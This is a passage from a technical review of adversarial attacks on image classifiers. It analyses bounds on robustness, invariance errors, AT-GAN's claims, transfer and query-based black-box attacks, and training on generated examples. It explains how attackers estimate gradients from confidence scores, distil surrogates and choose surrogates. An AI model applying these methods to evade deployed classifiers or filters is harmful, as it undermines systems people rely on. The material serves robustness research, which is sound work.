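When a classifier divides the codes into two equal halves, most codes lie close to the boundary. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels based only on whether the first number in the code is positive or negative. That number follows a standard bell curve, so it lies within 2 of zero about 95% of the time, which puts about 95% of codes within 2 of the boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, on which the proof relies, shows that no other boundary that divides the codes equally, however curved or complicated, has fewer codes near it.

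Fawzi and colleagues must assume that the generator is smooth to limit changes to the image rather than the code. Smooth means that a small step in the code cannot change the image by much. If a step of length 1 changes the image by at most $L$, the 83% figure applies to image changes of size $2L$. The result for the code does not need this assumption.

But the theorem counts every change in the classifier's answer, even a correct one. If a step turns a picture of a 4 into a picture of a 9, the classifier should change its answer. The bound therefore applies equally to a person who never makes an error. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that if people resist small changes to images, no smooth generator with a long code can describe natural images accurately. Their assumptions may not hold for photographs.

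A version that counts mistakes follows from the same inequality if the intended label is fixed. Suppose the generator draws a recognisable 7 for every code, and the classifier mislabels a share $e$ of these sevens. Then the share of codes within a distance $\eta$ of a mistake is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(e) + \eta\big)$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a bell-curve number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below $u$. With an error rate of 1%, at least 37% of codes have a mistake within a distance of 2, and 75% have one within 3. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% lowers these figures to 14% and 46%. If the classifier makes no mistakes at all, the bound is zero, as it should be.

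This derivation supports the idea that generated adversarial examples are ordinary errors found by searching. A classifier can have a low error rate on random digits and still have an error near a large share of them. PGD training does not aim to lower $e$, so it does not remove this problem. But the calculation assumes an ideal generator and shows only that the errors exist. A gradient-based search might still miss them.

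### Networks that ignore changes people can see

A network can also fail by keeping the same label when a change to the image alters its true class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls these errors invariance adversarial examples. In one of its pictures, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but an excessively invariant network still outputs "3". The idea comes from Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), whose definition allowed changes of any size and required the network's activations at some layer to stay the same. Tramèr and colleagues limit the size of the change and require only the final label to stay the same.

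Resistance to small perturbations does not extend to generated images because pixel distance is a poor measure of what people see. Let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes people give an image a different label. A network that resists changes only up to a budget below $\epsilon^*(x)$ may still be fooled by larger changes that people would disregard, while one that resists changes beyond $\epsilon^*(x)$ must give the old label to some images that people now put in another class. A single budget can't avoid both errors. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' ImageNet examples, an $\ell_2$ change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the bird easy to recognise.

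To find such images on MNIST, their program takes a digit, say an 8, and compares it with training images of other digits after small rotations and shifts. It picks the closest one, perhaps a 3, and changes the 8 toward it within the budget. In the version that limits the number of altered pixels, it groups the differences between the two images into clusters and tries copying some of the clusters into the 8. In a few experiments, people made the changes by hand.

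They made 100 images per automated attack and asked several people to label each one. An attack succeeded if at least about 70% of them agreed on a new label:

| Attack | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels changed, by any amount | 55% |
| Every pixel within 0.3, automated | 21% |
| Every pixel within 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Every pixel within 0.4, automated | 37% |
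| Every pixel within 0.4, by hand | 88% |

This test uses no classifier, so its result is about the budget itself. At 0.3, the budget Mądry and colleagues used to train their MNIST network, careful changes can alter the true label of about a quarter of digits.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a certified network from 2019. A proof guarantees that the network classifies 87% of test digits correctly, according to their original labels, under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The network agreed with people on 60% of the automated images but only 12% of the handmade ones, about as often as random guessing would. The 12% is exactly the share of images that people had not relabelled. By keeping the original labels, as the proof promised, the network got the relabelled images wrong.

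Tramèr and colleagues also found that the more robust a network was, the more often it disagreed with people. Even networks that resisted only changes below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones. Adversarial training can therefore cause errors as well as prevent them. They expect the same tradeoff on ImageNet once networks become robust to much larger changes, but all their measurements are on MNIST.

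How much excessive invariance contributes to the success of generated images is less clear. Song and colleagues' search starts with one image that should look like an 8 and ends with another that should too, but the network's prediction changes to "3". AT-GAN's two generators make a similar pair from each code. In both cases the prediction changes when it should stay the same, which is the opposite of excessive invariance.

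Without a limit on distance, every error, including calling the new 8 a "3", can be explained by saying that the network ignores whatever distinguishes the picture from a real image of the class it predicts. Tramèr and colleagues similarly point out that if changes are unlimited, any 3 that a network mistakes for an 8 would count as an invariance example for every real 8. Their result applies most directly when a generated digit lies within the budget of a real image from the wrong class. Dunn and colleagues' ten digits were not that close to any training image.

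Images that Song and colleagues made to fool Mądry's network did not fool a different PGD-trained network more often than an undefended one. A PGD-trained ResNet labelled 93.7% of the human-confirmed images correctly, and an undefended ResNet 92.7%. If PGD training made networks ignore the same visible features, the PGD-trained ResNet should have made more errors. This is only a rough check, but most of the errors seem to have been specific to the network under attack.

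Robust networks don't always ignore real changes in class. Bartoldson and colleagues' network often agreed with people on the new label of an altered CIFAR-10 image. But the study examined only images to which the network did not give the original label, so it excluded any cases where the network wrongly kept that label.

### AT-GAN's claim about distributions

Wang and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks may also fail because AT-GAN learns a more complete distribution of adversarial examples than perturbation attacks do. They also claim that this distribution nearly coincides with that of real data, but the attack could not succeed if it did.

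For two distributions of images, $P_a$ from the attack generator and $P_g$ from the ordinary one, the total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of images $S$:

$$\text{TV}(P_a, P_g) = \max_S |P_a(S) - P_g(S)|$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Take one intended label, such as "7", and let $S$ be all the images to which the classifier gives some other label. Assume that this happens for 1% of the ordinary generator's sevens and 91% of the attack generator's. Then the total variation distance is at least $0.91 - 0.01 = 0.90$. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a lower limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure that Wang and colleagues use:

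$$\text{KL}(P_a \,\|\, P_g) \;\ge\; 2\,\text{TV}^2 \;\ge\; 2 \times 0.90^2 = 1.62$$

Identical distributions have a KL divergence of zero. Pinsker's inequality is also generous here. Calculating the divergence directly from the two error rates gives a limit of 3.89:

$$0.91 \ln\frac{0.91}{0.01} + 0.09 \ln\frac{0.09}{0.99} \approx 3.89$$

The rates are assumed but realistic. AT-GAN's success rate against PGD-trained network A on MNIST was 91.4%, but the network's reported error of 0.9% is for real test digits, not for the ordinary generator's output. Even if the network mislabelled 10% of ordinary generated sevens, the total variation distance would still be at least 0.81.

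Wang and colleagues base their claim on two theorems. The first is that the attack generator's distribution converges to the ordinary generator's as their outputs get closer. The second is that an ideally trained GAN reproduces the distribution of real data. The proof of the first theorem has a gap because it incorrectly assumes that if two generators produce nearly the same image from each code, they also assign nearly the same probability density to each image.

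Suppose an image has only two pixels and the code is one random number $z$ between 0 and 1. The ordinary generator outputs $(z, 0)$ and the attack generator outputs $(z, 0.001)$. For every code, the two images differ by just 0.001, but the generators never produce the same image, so a classifier that checks the second pixel can always tell them apart. The total variation distance between their output distributions is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite. Both stay the same if the difference shrinks from 0.001 to a millionth.

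Real generators can behave the same way because their codes usually contain far fewer numbers than their images have pixels. Their outputs therefore form a thin surface in pixel space, and a slight shift can move the whole surface off its old position. Wang and colleagues' assumption does imply a small Wasserstein distance, which is how far one would have to move the images of one distribution, on average, to obtain the other. But the attack success rate can be high even when this distance is small, as ordinary adversarial perturbations show.

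The images can also be entirely natural and still have a very different distribution. Suppose someone runs the ordinary generator and keeps only the 1% of images that the classifier gets wrong. The ordinary generator could have produced every one of these images, but the KL divergence of their distribution from its usual output is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. An attack generator might do something similar far more efficiently.

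The evidence for a "more complete" distribution is also weak. It consists of the t-SNE plots, in which AT-GAN's images cluster by class and other attacks' images mix. These plots show whether an image's nearest neighbours belong to the same class, but not how varied the images are. A generator that produced only slight variations on ten adversarial digits would also make ten neat clusters. The mixing of PGD's images is unsurprising, because a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length near 8 can easily exceed the distance between neighbouring digits, even though no pixel changes by more than 0.3.

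A test for completeness would have to check whether AT-GAN also produces the kinds of errors that other attacks find. A high success rate doesn't establish completeness, because a generator could reach 100% by producing only one type of error.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Distance, errors among natural images and excessive invariance could all contribute, but they predict different results in some experiments:

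| Experiment | If distance is the main cause | If errors among natural images are | If excessive invariance is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train one network design at several pixel budgets, then repeat the same generator attack | success falls as the protected region grows | success changes little unless ordinary accuracy does | success rises with the budget |
| Test ordinary images that lie as far from the training set as the attack images | the network often mislabels them | it mislabels few of them | it mislabels mainly those close to another class |
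| Run an untargeted attack and record the wrong labels | no particular pattern | classes that the network already confuses | the class of the nearest training image with another label |

The evidence on training budgets comes mostly from comparing an undefended network with one trained at a single budget. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, PGD training slightly reduced the latent attack's success on all three datasets. In Wang and colleagues' MNIST tests, it made the latent search more successful against three of the four networks and barely weakened AT-GAN. Most of these changes are small compared with the effect of the same training on PGD attacks, which fits the idea that errors among natural images are the main cause. The increases for three networks suggest that excessive invariance may also contribute. Testing a series of budgets would be more informative, provided people also checked the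 labels, because a more robust network may cause the generator to produce more images that no longer show the intended digit.

In the second experiment, high accuracy on ordinary test digits is evidence against distance alone as the explanation. A proper test would match each attack image with a real image at the same distance, and would measure distance in more than one norm.

The third experiment has to be untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses which wrong label to aim for, so the results show which wrong labels the network can be made to give, but not which ones it tends to give.

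## Attacks on black-box models by transfer and by queries

The latent search, AT-GAN and guided diffusion all need gradients from the classifier they attack. An attacker without the target's parameters has to compute those gradients on a surrogate model or estimate them by querying the target. On PGD-trained classifiers of digits, clothing and faces, images generated against a surrogate succeeded far less often than images generated with access to the target. Query attacks have reduced the accuracy of some "adversarially trained" classifiers to below 10%, but those classifiers were hardly more robust than ordinary ones.

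### How an attack transfers

Transfer is easiest to follow in a linear classifier with weights $w$, whose margin $y\,(w \cdot x)$ is positive when the classifier is right. An attacker who doesn't know $w$ computes the attack on a surrogate with weights $v$, moving each feature by $\epsilon$ against the sign of $v_i$. If none of the surrogate's weights is zero, the target's margin falls by

$$\epsilon \sum_i w_i \, \text{sign}(v_i) \;=\; \epsilon\,\|w\|_1\,(2p - 1)$$

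where $p$ is the share of the target's total weight that lies on features where the two classifiers' weights have the same sign. If they always agree, the attack does as much damage as a white-box attack. At 75% agreement it does half as much, and at 50% the changes cancel out.

Undefended networks trained on similar data tend to rely on similar features, so attacks often transfer between them. PGD training changes which features a network uses. In the earlier example with one strong feature and 900 weak ones, the ordinarily trained classifier relied on the weak features and the robust classifier on the strong one. An attack computed on a classifier that only averages the weak features does not change the strong one, so the robust classifier keeps its 95% accuracy however large the allowed perturbation. An attack computed on a robust surrogate would at least change the feature that the target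 uses.

An image generated from noise is not bound by a limit on pixel changes, so this formula doesn't apply to it directly. It still transfers only if both networks misclassify it.

### The first tests with generated images

Wang and colleagues made AT-GAN images against one network and submitted them to another. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the images went from network A to network C, and on CelebA from a plain convolutional network to VGG. These are the shares of images that the PGD-trained targets mislabelled:

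| Images | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered test images | 1.0% | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| FGSM, transferred | 4.6% | 14.8% | 4.1% |
| PGD, transferred | 4.1% | 14.6% | 4.1% |
| Latent search, transferred | 20.1% | 30.3% | 38.8% |
| AT-GAN, transferred | 17.2% | 15.2% | 17.6% |
| AT-GAN, with access to the target | 90.0% | 91.6% | 97.8% |

AT-GAN's result on Fashion-MNIST is weak. The target already mislabels one in ten ordinary test images, and AT-GAN raises that error rate by only about five percentage points. PGD raises it by nearly as much. On MNIST and CelebA, AT-GAN adds 15 or 16 points. A fairer baseline would be the target's error rate on images from the unmodified generator, which could be higher than on real test images.

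PGD training protected classifiers much better against transferred AT-GAN images than against white-box ones. Transferred images fooled undefended classifiers 65.3% of the time on MNIST, 58.0% on Fashion-MNIST and 63.7% on CelebA, and PGD training cut these rates by roughly three quarters. When AT-GAN could train against the target itself, PGD training lowered its success rate by less than ten percentage points.

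It is unclear how far this generalises, because each dataset has only one pair of source and target models. Networks A and C differ only in the size and number of their convolutional filters, so transfer between them is probably easier than between unrelated designs.

Wang and colleagues also don't state how they trained the source networks. PGD images from network A fooled the undefended network C on 97.5% of MNIST digits, which suggests that at least those images came from an undefended source. It is less clear whether they tested the defended targets on the same images. On CelebA, latent-search images fooled the undefended VGG only 9.6% of the time but the PGD-trained VGG 38.8% of the time, an odd result if both were tested on the same images. An undefended source would make the test harder for the attacker than a robust one would.

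Song and colleagues ran a cleaner test on MNIST. They took the images that their latent search had made against Mądry's PGD-trained network, kept those that people assigned to the intended digit, and submitted them to five other classifiers. The table shows how many each classifier labelled correctly:

| Classifier | Unaltered digits | Generated digits | Generated digits with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
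| Mądry's design, undefended | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, undefended | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, PGD-trained | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Certified, Raghunathan and colleagues | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Certified, Kolter and Wong | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

All of these images fool the network the search attacked. An undefended network with the same architecture labels 95.1% of them correctly, so the errors depend much more on the learned weights than on the architecture.

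The noise could change each pixel by up to 0.3. It made the images transfer better to every classifier except Raghunathan and colleagues'. Accuracy dropped most on Kolter and Wong's network, from 84.3% without noise to 63.0% with it. But the noise was three times the size that the network's certificate covers, so the 84.3% is a better measure of what the generator achieved.

### How many "transfers" are bad drawings

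Automatic counts overstate transfer rates by a larger proportion than white-box success rates. If a generator produces an image of a class other than the intended one, and both networks classify it correctly, the image still counts as fooling the source network and transferring to the target. If 10% of a generator's images are like this, they make up about a ninth of a 90% white-box success rate but more than half of a 17% transfer rate.

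Song and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. People confirmed the intended digit on 85.2% of the images made without noise, and the PGD-trained ResNet mislabelled 6.3% of those. If the ResNet had also given some other label to every image that people rejected, an automatic count over the whole set would have been

$$0.852 \times 6.3\% + 14.8\% \;\approx\; 20.2\%$$

Wang and colleagues' rerun of the latent search, which used no human labels, transferred to their PGD-trained network at a rate of 20.1%. The close match is partly luck, since the networks differ and the ResNet may have given some rejected images their intended label. But badly drawn images alone could clearly triple a transfer rate of this size. Wang and colleagues suggest that the latent search transfers better than AT-GAN because its images are less realistic.

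### What "moderate transferability" amounts to

Both teams describe their results as moderate transferability. Song and colleagues report success rates from 4.9% to 22.9% without noise and up to 37.0% with it, while Wang and colleagues report 15.2% to 17.6% on PGD-trained targets.

Whether such rates are dangerous depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each image succeeds with probability $r$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ images works is

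$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

At a 6.3% success rate, the attacker needs 11 images for a better than even chance of causing at least one error. At AT-GAN's 17.2%, four are enough. With ordinary test digits, of which the same ResNet mislabels 0.6%, the attacker would need more than 100. Even at the lower rate, the generated images cause errors about ten times as often as ordinary digits, on a PGD-trained network that the attacker has never seen. That matters if the attacker can keep trying without penalty, as with uploads to an automated filter, but much less if the attacker has one chance or needs a particular wrong label.

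### Diffusion attacks and the choice of surrogate

Transfer attacks on ImageNet classifiers have improved mainly by relying less on properties specific to one surrogate model. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* describes APA, which edits a photograph by tuning a diffusion model to reproduce it, then using a surrogate's gradients to change the photograph's latent code.

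A simple version of APA, with an undefended ResNet-50 as surrogate, fooled the surrogate on 96.8% of images but other undefended networks on only 48.3%. Averaging the gradient over several unfinished versions of each picture, which were also resized and brightened at random, lowered success on the surrogate to 92.1% but raised it on the other networks to 62.4%. Averaging keeps the changes that work on many versions of a picture, and those changes are more likely to work on a different network. The strongest version, APA-GC, which computes the gradient through all the denoising steps it uses, reached 88.0%.

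Transfer also depends on how well the surrogate matches the target. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, APA-GC fooled the larger ResNet-152 on 98.4% of images and Swin-B, a transformer, on 63.8%. With ViT-B, another transformer, as the surrogate, the rates were 75.4% for ResNet-152 and 73.4% for Swin-B. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can't be sure of choosing a good surrogate.

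### "Adversarially trained" targets with little robustness

Many papers on ImageNet transfer report success against "adversarially trained" models that turn out to be Inception networks from around 2017. Their developers used ensemble adversarial training, as did those of PAR-AdvGAN's targets. The APA tests show how little protection this training gives, because they also include an undefended Inception-v3 and a newer adversarially trained transformer, ViT-B-CvSt. These are the shares of images that each network mislabelled when ViT-B was the surrogate:

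| Attack | Undefended Inception-v3 | Ensemble-trained Inception-v3 | Adversarially trained ViT-B-CvSt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 6.8% | 8.4% |
| tAdv (changes texture) | 22.8% | 17.7% | 11.3% |
| DiffPGD with momentum | 40.9% | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| SAE (shifts colours) | 26.9% | 25.7% | 38.9% |
| ACA | 58.8% | 59.8% | 51.1% |
| APA-SG (faster, approximate gradient) | 67.6% | 66.8% | 45.6% |
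| APA-GC | 74.8% | 72.5% | 42.1% |

Ensemble training reduced the success of both APA versions by less than three points and didn't reduce ACA's at all. It had some effect on DiffPGD, which starts by adding a conventional bounded perturbation.

The adversarially trained transformer was much harder for APA-GC to fool, although its architecture resembles the surrogate's, which should have made transfer easier. APA-GC was the strongest attack on both Inception networks, but on the transformer it did worse than ACA and APA-SG. The colour attack SAE fooled the transformer more often than it fooled either Inception network, while tAdv's success rate barely exceeded the transformer's error rate on unaltered photographs. These results fit the difference in how the networks were trained. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine pixel patterns, but a colour shift can move every pixel far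 outside the perturbation budget.

ACA's 51.1% still looks high for a robust target, but it includes the 8.4% of photographs that the network mislabels even without an attack. ACA also changes pictures so heavily that some may no longer show the labelled object, and counting those as successes inflates the figure too. Even with generous allowances for both, diffusion edits probably transfer to this robust network more often than small perturbations do, because they can make much larger changes.

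### Small perturbations against current robust models

*RobustBlack* shows the same problem in research on ordinary perturbations. It surveys ten theories of why adversarial examples transfer and lists a representative experiment for each. Five of the experiments used no adversarially trained target, three used targets trained with FGSM, and only two used targets trained with PGD. The attack budgets were also often large.

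The benchmark tests 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet models from RobustBench, with changes limited to 4/255 per pixel. LGV, which collects many slightly different versions of its surrogate model, fooled an undefended model on 87.39% of images and a 2020 model by Salman and colleagues on 2.17%. The 3.56% reported earlier for TREMBA, which uses a bounded generator, comes from the same benchmark.

These rates are low partly because the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if it changes the label that the network gave the unaltered picture, so the network's mistakes on unaltered pictures don't add to the score. The APA tests and Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark of bounded generators count every misclassified picture.

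Models that did well under AutoAttack also did well against the black-box attacks, so the leaderboard's white-box scores are a reasonable guide to black-box robustness against small perturbations. Within a family of defences, a larger network or a different architecture made little difference.

An attacker can recover some of the lost success by using a robust surrogate, which raised success rates in the benchmark by an average of 6.49 percentage points across attacks and targets. The most striking gain was for BASES, which attacks several surrogates at once and uses the target's outputs to set how much each one counts. Its success rate against the most robust models rose from 1.26% to 12.55% with recent robust models as surrogates. Publishing a robust model's weights therefore helps people attack other robust models, though BASES still failed on most images.

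The linear example predicts this effect, because a robust surrogate's gradient points to features that a robust target also uses. There is less reason to expect the effect for images found by a latent search, which can change a digit's strokes with any surrogate. Song and colleagues' MNIST images came from a PGD-trained source, yet they fooled the PGD-trained ResNet slightly less often than the undefended one, and much less often when noise was added. One experiment on digits is not enough to tell whether robust surrogates help generated images transfer on ImageNet.

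### Estimating a gradient from replies

If the target returns its confidences, the attacker can measure a slope by making two queries at slightly different images. Let $S(x)$ be the logarithm of the target's confidence in some wrong label, $u$ a random direction and $\eta$ a small number. The attacker queries $x$ and $x + \eta u$ and computes

$$\frac{S(x + \eta u) - S(x)}{\eta}$$

If $S$ rises from −3.00 to −2.98 when $\eta$ is 0.01, the slope in direction $u$ is 2. One such slope contains little information, so the attacker repeats the measurement with $q$ random directions and averages the directions, weighted by their slopes:

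$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{k=1}^{q} \frac{S(x + \eta u_k) - S(x)}{\eta}\, u_k$$

The vector $\hat g$ then takes the place of the gradient in a PGD-like step.

This method works poorly when the image has many dimensions. If the image has $m$ values and the attacker uses $q$ directions, with $m$ much larger than $q$, the cosine of the angle between $\hat g$ and the true gradient is typically about $\sqrt{q/m}$. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so 30 directions give a cosine of about 0.014, little better than a random guess. The latent code of Stable Diffusion has one number for every 48 pixel values, so 30 directions give a cosine of about 0.1, about seven times as large. A generative model therefore gives a query attacker a smaller space to search, as well as more natural images.

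### Teaching a surrogate to imitate the target

Instead of estimating gradients for each image, the black-box version of AdvGAN uses queries to train a surrogate. Xiao and colleagues call this distillation. They collect images that the target, $b$, did not train on, query the target with them, and train the surrogate $h$ to give the same confidences:

$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(h(x),\, b(x))\big]$$

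where $H$ is the usual classification loss with the target's confidences in place of a correct label. In static distillation, this happens once. The attacker then trains AdvGAN's generator on the finished surrogate as if it were the target.

Static distillation teaches the surrogate how the target labels ordinary images, but the attack depends on how it labels altered ones. Dynamic distillation therefore alternates between two updates:

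1. The attacker trains the generator against the current surrogate.
2. The attacker queries the target with the generator's new images and trains the surrogate on those replies, together with the replies for the original images.

If the generator finds a change that fools only the surrogate, the next update teaches the surrogate that the target isn't fooled, and the generator has to find something else. The success rates on undefended networks show how much this helps:

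| Undefended target | Static distillation | Dynamic distillation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, network B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, network C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The surrogate for the MNIST networks had the same architecture as network C, which is probably why static distillation worked so well on network C and so poorly on network A. Dynamic distillation almost removed the advantage of a matching architecture. On CIFAR-10, AdvGAN was still less successful with dynamic distillation than with access to the target, when it fooled the Wide ResNet on 99.3% of images.

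AdvGAN's black-box attack still depends on transferability, although Xiao and colleagues conclude that it doesn't. The generator learns only from the surrogate's gradients, so its images have to transfer from the surrogate to the target. The queries help by making the surrogate respond more like the target to the altered images. Xiao and colleagues don't report how many queries this took. The total is likely to be large, because each round queries the target with a whole set of altered images, but the finished generator can alter any number of further images without queries.

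Success rates were much lower on defended networks. Against versions of MNIST network B, the black-box attack succeeded on 11.5% of images after FGSM training, 10.3% after ensemble training and 12.2% after PGD training. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the corresponding figures were 15.96%, 12.47% and 24.28%. Against the PGD-trained ResNet, the generator improved only slightly on transferred FGSM images, which fooled that network 22.96% of the time.

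But these numbers don't show that adversarial training stops a distillation attack, because Xiao and colleagues distilled the undefended network and then tested the images on the defended one, as in their semi-white-box tests. An attacker who queried the defended network would train a surrogate that imitates its robustness too. The surrogate seems to matter even in these tests, since images made through distillation fooled the PGD-trained network B on 12.2% of digits, compared with 6.6% for images made with full access to its undefended version.

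### Queries inside the diffusion process

Chen and colleagues (2026) query the target while a diffusion model regenerates a photograph. They run the last 5 of 20 denoising steps in reverse to obtain a latent code, then denoise it again. At the starting code and after each of the five steps, a score-based algorithm adjusts the code to raise the target's confidence in whichever wrong label currently ranks highest. Each of the six rounds can use up to 60 or 120 queries, so an image takes at most 360 or 720. A round can change each number in the code by no more than 0.1, but the attack does not limit how much the final image's pixels change.

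They tried six score-based algorithms on eleven undefended ImageNet classifiers. The best, ZOsignSGD, moves every number in the code by the sign of the gradient estimate described above. It reduced average accuracy from 89.4% to 21.3% with 360 queries per image, and to 12.1% with 720. SimBA still left accuracy at 70.8% after 720 queries. It changes one number at a time, so 720 queries can't cover a code with thousands of numbers.

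Two additions make the attack stronger. "Rival guidance" steers the diffusion model toward the highest-ranked wrong label, using one more query per step. "Prompt search" uses up to 61 extra queries per step to find a slightly altered description of the original object that makes the target less accurate. Alone, each lowers accuracy less than the latent changes do. On ResNet-50, rival guidance alone left 85.2% accuracy and prompt search alone left 67.9%, compared with 20.8% for the latent changes.

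The next table gives the accuracy under attack of four adversarially trained classifiers: Inception-v3 trained on its own adversarial examples (adv), two ensemble-trained versions of Inception-v3 (ens3 and ens4), and an ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2. The last column gives the average for the eleven undefended classifiers.

| Attack | adv | ens3 | ens4 | Inception-ResNet | Average | Undefended |
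|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 90.3% | 83.2% | 89.4% |
| DiffAttack, transferred | 42.6% | 40.9% | 40.9% | 51.2% | 43.9% | 39.4% |
| ACA, transferred | 35.4% | 32.6% | 33.2% | 40.4% | 35.4% | 38.6% |
| NatADiff, transferred | 33.6% | 34.4% | 33.4% | 36.7% | 34.5% | 34.3% |
| APA-SG, transferred | 24.5% | 24.1% | 24.2% | 31.3% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| APA-GC, transferred | 14.9% | 16.1% | 15.5% | 19.6% | 16.5% | 17.7% |
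| 360 queries | 15.9% | 12.5% | 12.1% | 21.3% | 15.5% | 21.3% |
| 665 queries, with prompt search | 9.9% | 8.8% | 8.0% | 14.7% | 10.4% | 15.4% |
| 720 queries | 10.1% | 8.1% | 7.0% | 13.2% | 9.6% | 12.1% |
| 725 queries, with strong rival guidance | 6.2% | 4.1% | 4.0% | 7.5% | 5.5% | 6.1% |

The defended classifiers did slightly worse than the undefended ones under every query attack. Their lower starting accuracy doesn't explain the gap, because after 360 queries they kept 19% of their original accuracy, while the undefended classifiers kept 24%. None of the four had PGD training, so the table shows that the attack works without the target's gradients but doesn't show that it defeats strong adversarial training.

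DiffAttack, which edits photographs in much the same way but computes the gradients directly, fooled stronger targets, robust ImageNet models, on 45.2% and 92.5% of images in the two tests described earlier. As a rough guide, these white-box results suggest that a query attack on such a model could succeed often, but it would probably need more queries or larger changes than it did here.

The comparison with transfer attacks favours queries somewhat, because each transfer figure is an average over many surrogates, while a real attacker would try to choose a good one. In the APA tests, APA-GC reduced an undefended Inception-v3's accuracy to 25.2% with ViT-B as the surrogate and to 6.5% with ResNet-50. The clearer advantage of querying is image quality. With 720 queries and no guidance, Chen and colleagues' images had an FID of 59.6 on the undefended classifiers, compared with 72.0 for APA-GC.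 Strong rival guidance raised the query attack's FID to 67.4. People didn't label these images, so some of the guided attack's extra successes may be images whose true class changed.

Accuracy falls steadily as the attack is allowed more queries. Raising the limit from 180 to 1,440 queries per image (30 to 240 per round) lowered average accuracy across ResNet-50 and ViT-B from 53.9% to 7.4%. The attack takes about ten seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card. It is this fast because it queries the target with decoded images before denoising is finished. A version that finished denoising before every query took more than four times as long.

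The attack needs the target's confidence scores, so a service that returns only labels is much harder to attack this way. Chen and colleagues adapted an existing label-only method, Latent-HSJA, to the same diffusion model. The method starts from a picture of another class and moves along the border between labels toward the original photograph. With 360 queries it left ResNet-50 at 37.9% accuracy, compared with 20.8% for the score-based attack. With 7,200 queries it did worse, leaving 45.2%. The extra queries bring each picture closer to the original but keep it at the border, so rounding the pixels to save an ordinary 8-bit file often restores the correct label.

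Operators can also keep returning confidence scores but make them less useful to attackers. *RobustBlack* reviews defences that add random noise to each query or to the network's internal signals, which makes the slope harder to estimate from small differences between replies. Another defence alters the returned scores to mislead score-based attacks. In one study, preprocessing that the attacker didn't know about made query attacks about seven times less effective, but attacks designed to account for it overcame it easily.

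## Training classifiers on generated examples

A defender can run the attacker's generator during training and teach the classifier the intended labels of the generated images. This appears to work well against a fixed generator, but it failed when Dunn and colleagues retrained the generator after each round of defence.

### Thirty rounds of retraining

Dunn and colleagues took the network design from Mądry's public MNIST contest and alternated between attack and defence. Each round had two phases:

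1. They retrained the generator for 5,000 steps to fool the current classifier, always starting from the same ordinary GAN.
2. They added 80,000 of its images to those from all earlier rounds and continued training the classifier on the whole collection, until it gave almost every image the intended label.

In the first few rounds, retraining the generator raised the share of generated images that fooled the classifier to over 80%. The same happened after 30 rounds, when the collection held about 2.4 million generated images, 40 times the number of real MNIST training digits. The classifier may well have resisted the earlier generators, but the generator still found new errors within 5,000 steps. Dunn and colleagues think a generator with no distance limit is unlikely to run out of new errors to find.

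The 80% is a misclassification rate, and people did not check what these images showed. They labelled images only in the separate experiments on pretrained classifiers. The retraining rounds also used the attack loss on four steps in ten, instead of one in ten. Using it more often tends to make images less realistic, so some of the images probably no longer showed the intended digit.

The classifier also trained for a whole round on images from generators that had stopped learning, so the attacks didn't adapt as it changed. PGD training, by contrast, computes new attacks on the current network for every batch. Ensemble adversarial training has the same weakness as the generator method. The experiment didn't test alternating between the generator and the classifier every few steps, which would be closer to the min-max objective.

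### A fixed generator and one that adapts

In a parallel test, Dunn and colleagues trained the same network design on images from Song and colleagues' latent search. The classifier soon resisted the attack. The test took 300 updates of 64 images each, or 19,200 images in total.

The two defences try to solve different problems. Against the latent search, the classifier has to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z,y}\Big[\max_{z' \text{ near } z} J(\theta,\, G(z', y),\, y)\Big]$$

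and against a generator that retrains, it has to minimise

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,y}\big[J(\theta,\, G_\phi(z, y),\, y)\big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the generator's weights, restricted to those that still give recognisable images of the intended class. In the first problem, every image the attacker can submit comes from one unchanging generator, so the classifier only has to learn that generator's output. In the second, the attacker can change which images the generator is able to produce. A classifier that labels all of one generator's images correctly may still fail on those of another.

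The tests also used different schedules. The latent search made new images for every classifier update, while the retrained generator changed only once per round. This difference may partly explain why the defence worked better against the latent search.

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, also trained classifiers on latent-search images. Their results include the cost in accuracy on real images:

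| Dataset | Real images, before | Real images, after | Latent-search images, before | Latent-search images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 12.8% | 84.5% |
| SVHN | 97.8% | 96.4% | 14.9% | 86.4% |
| CelebA | 98.0% | 96.9% | 16.2% | 85.9% |

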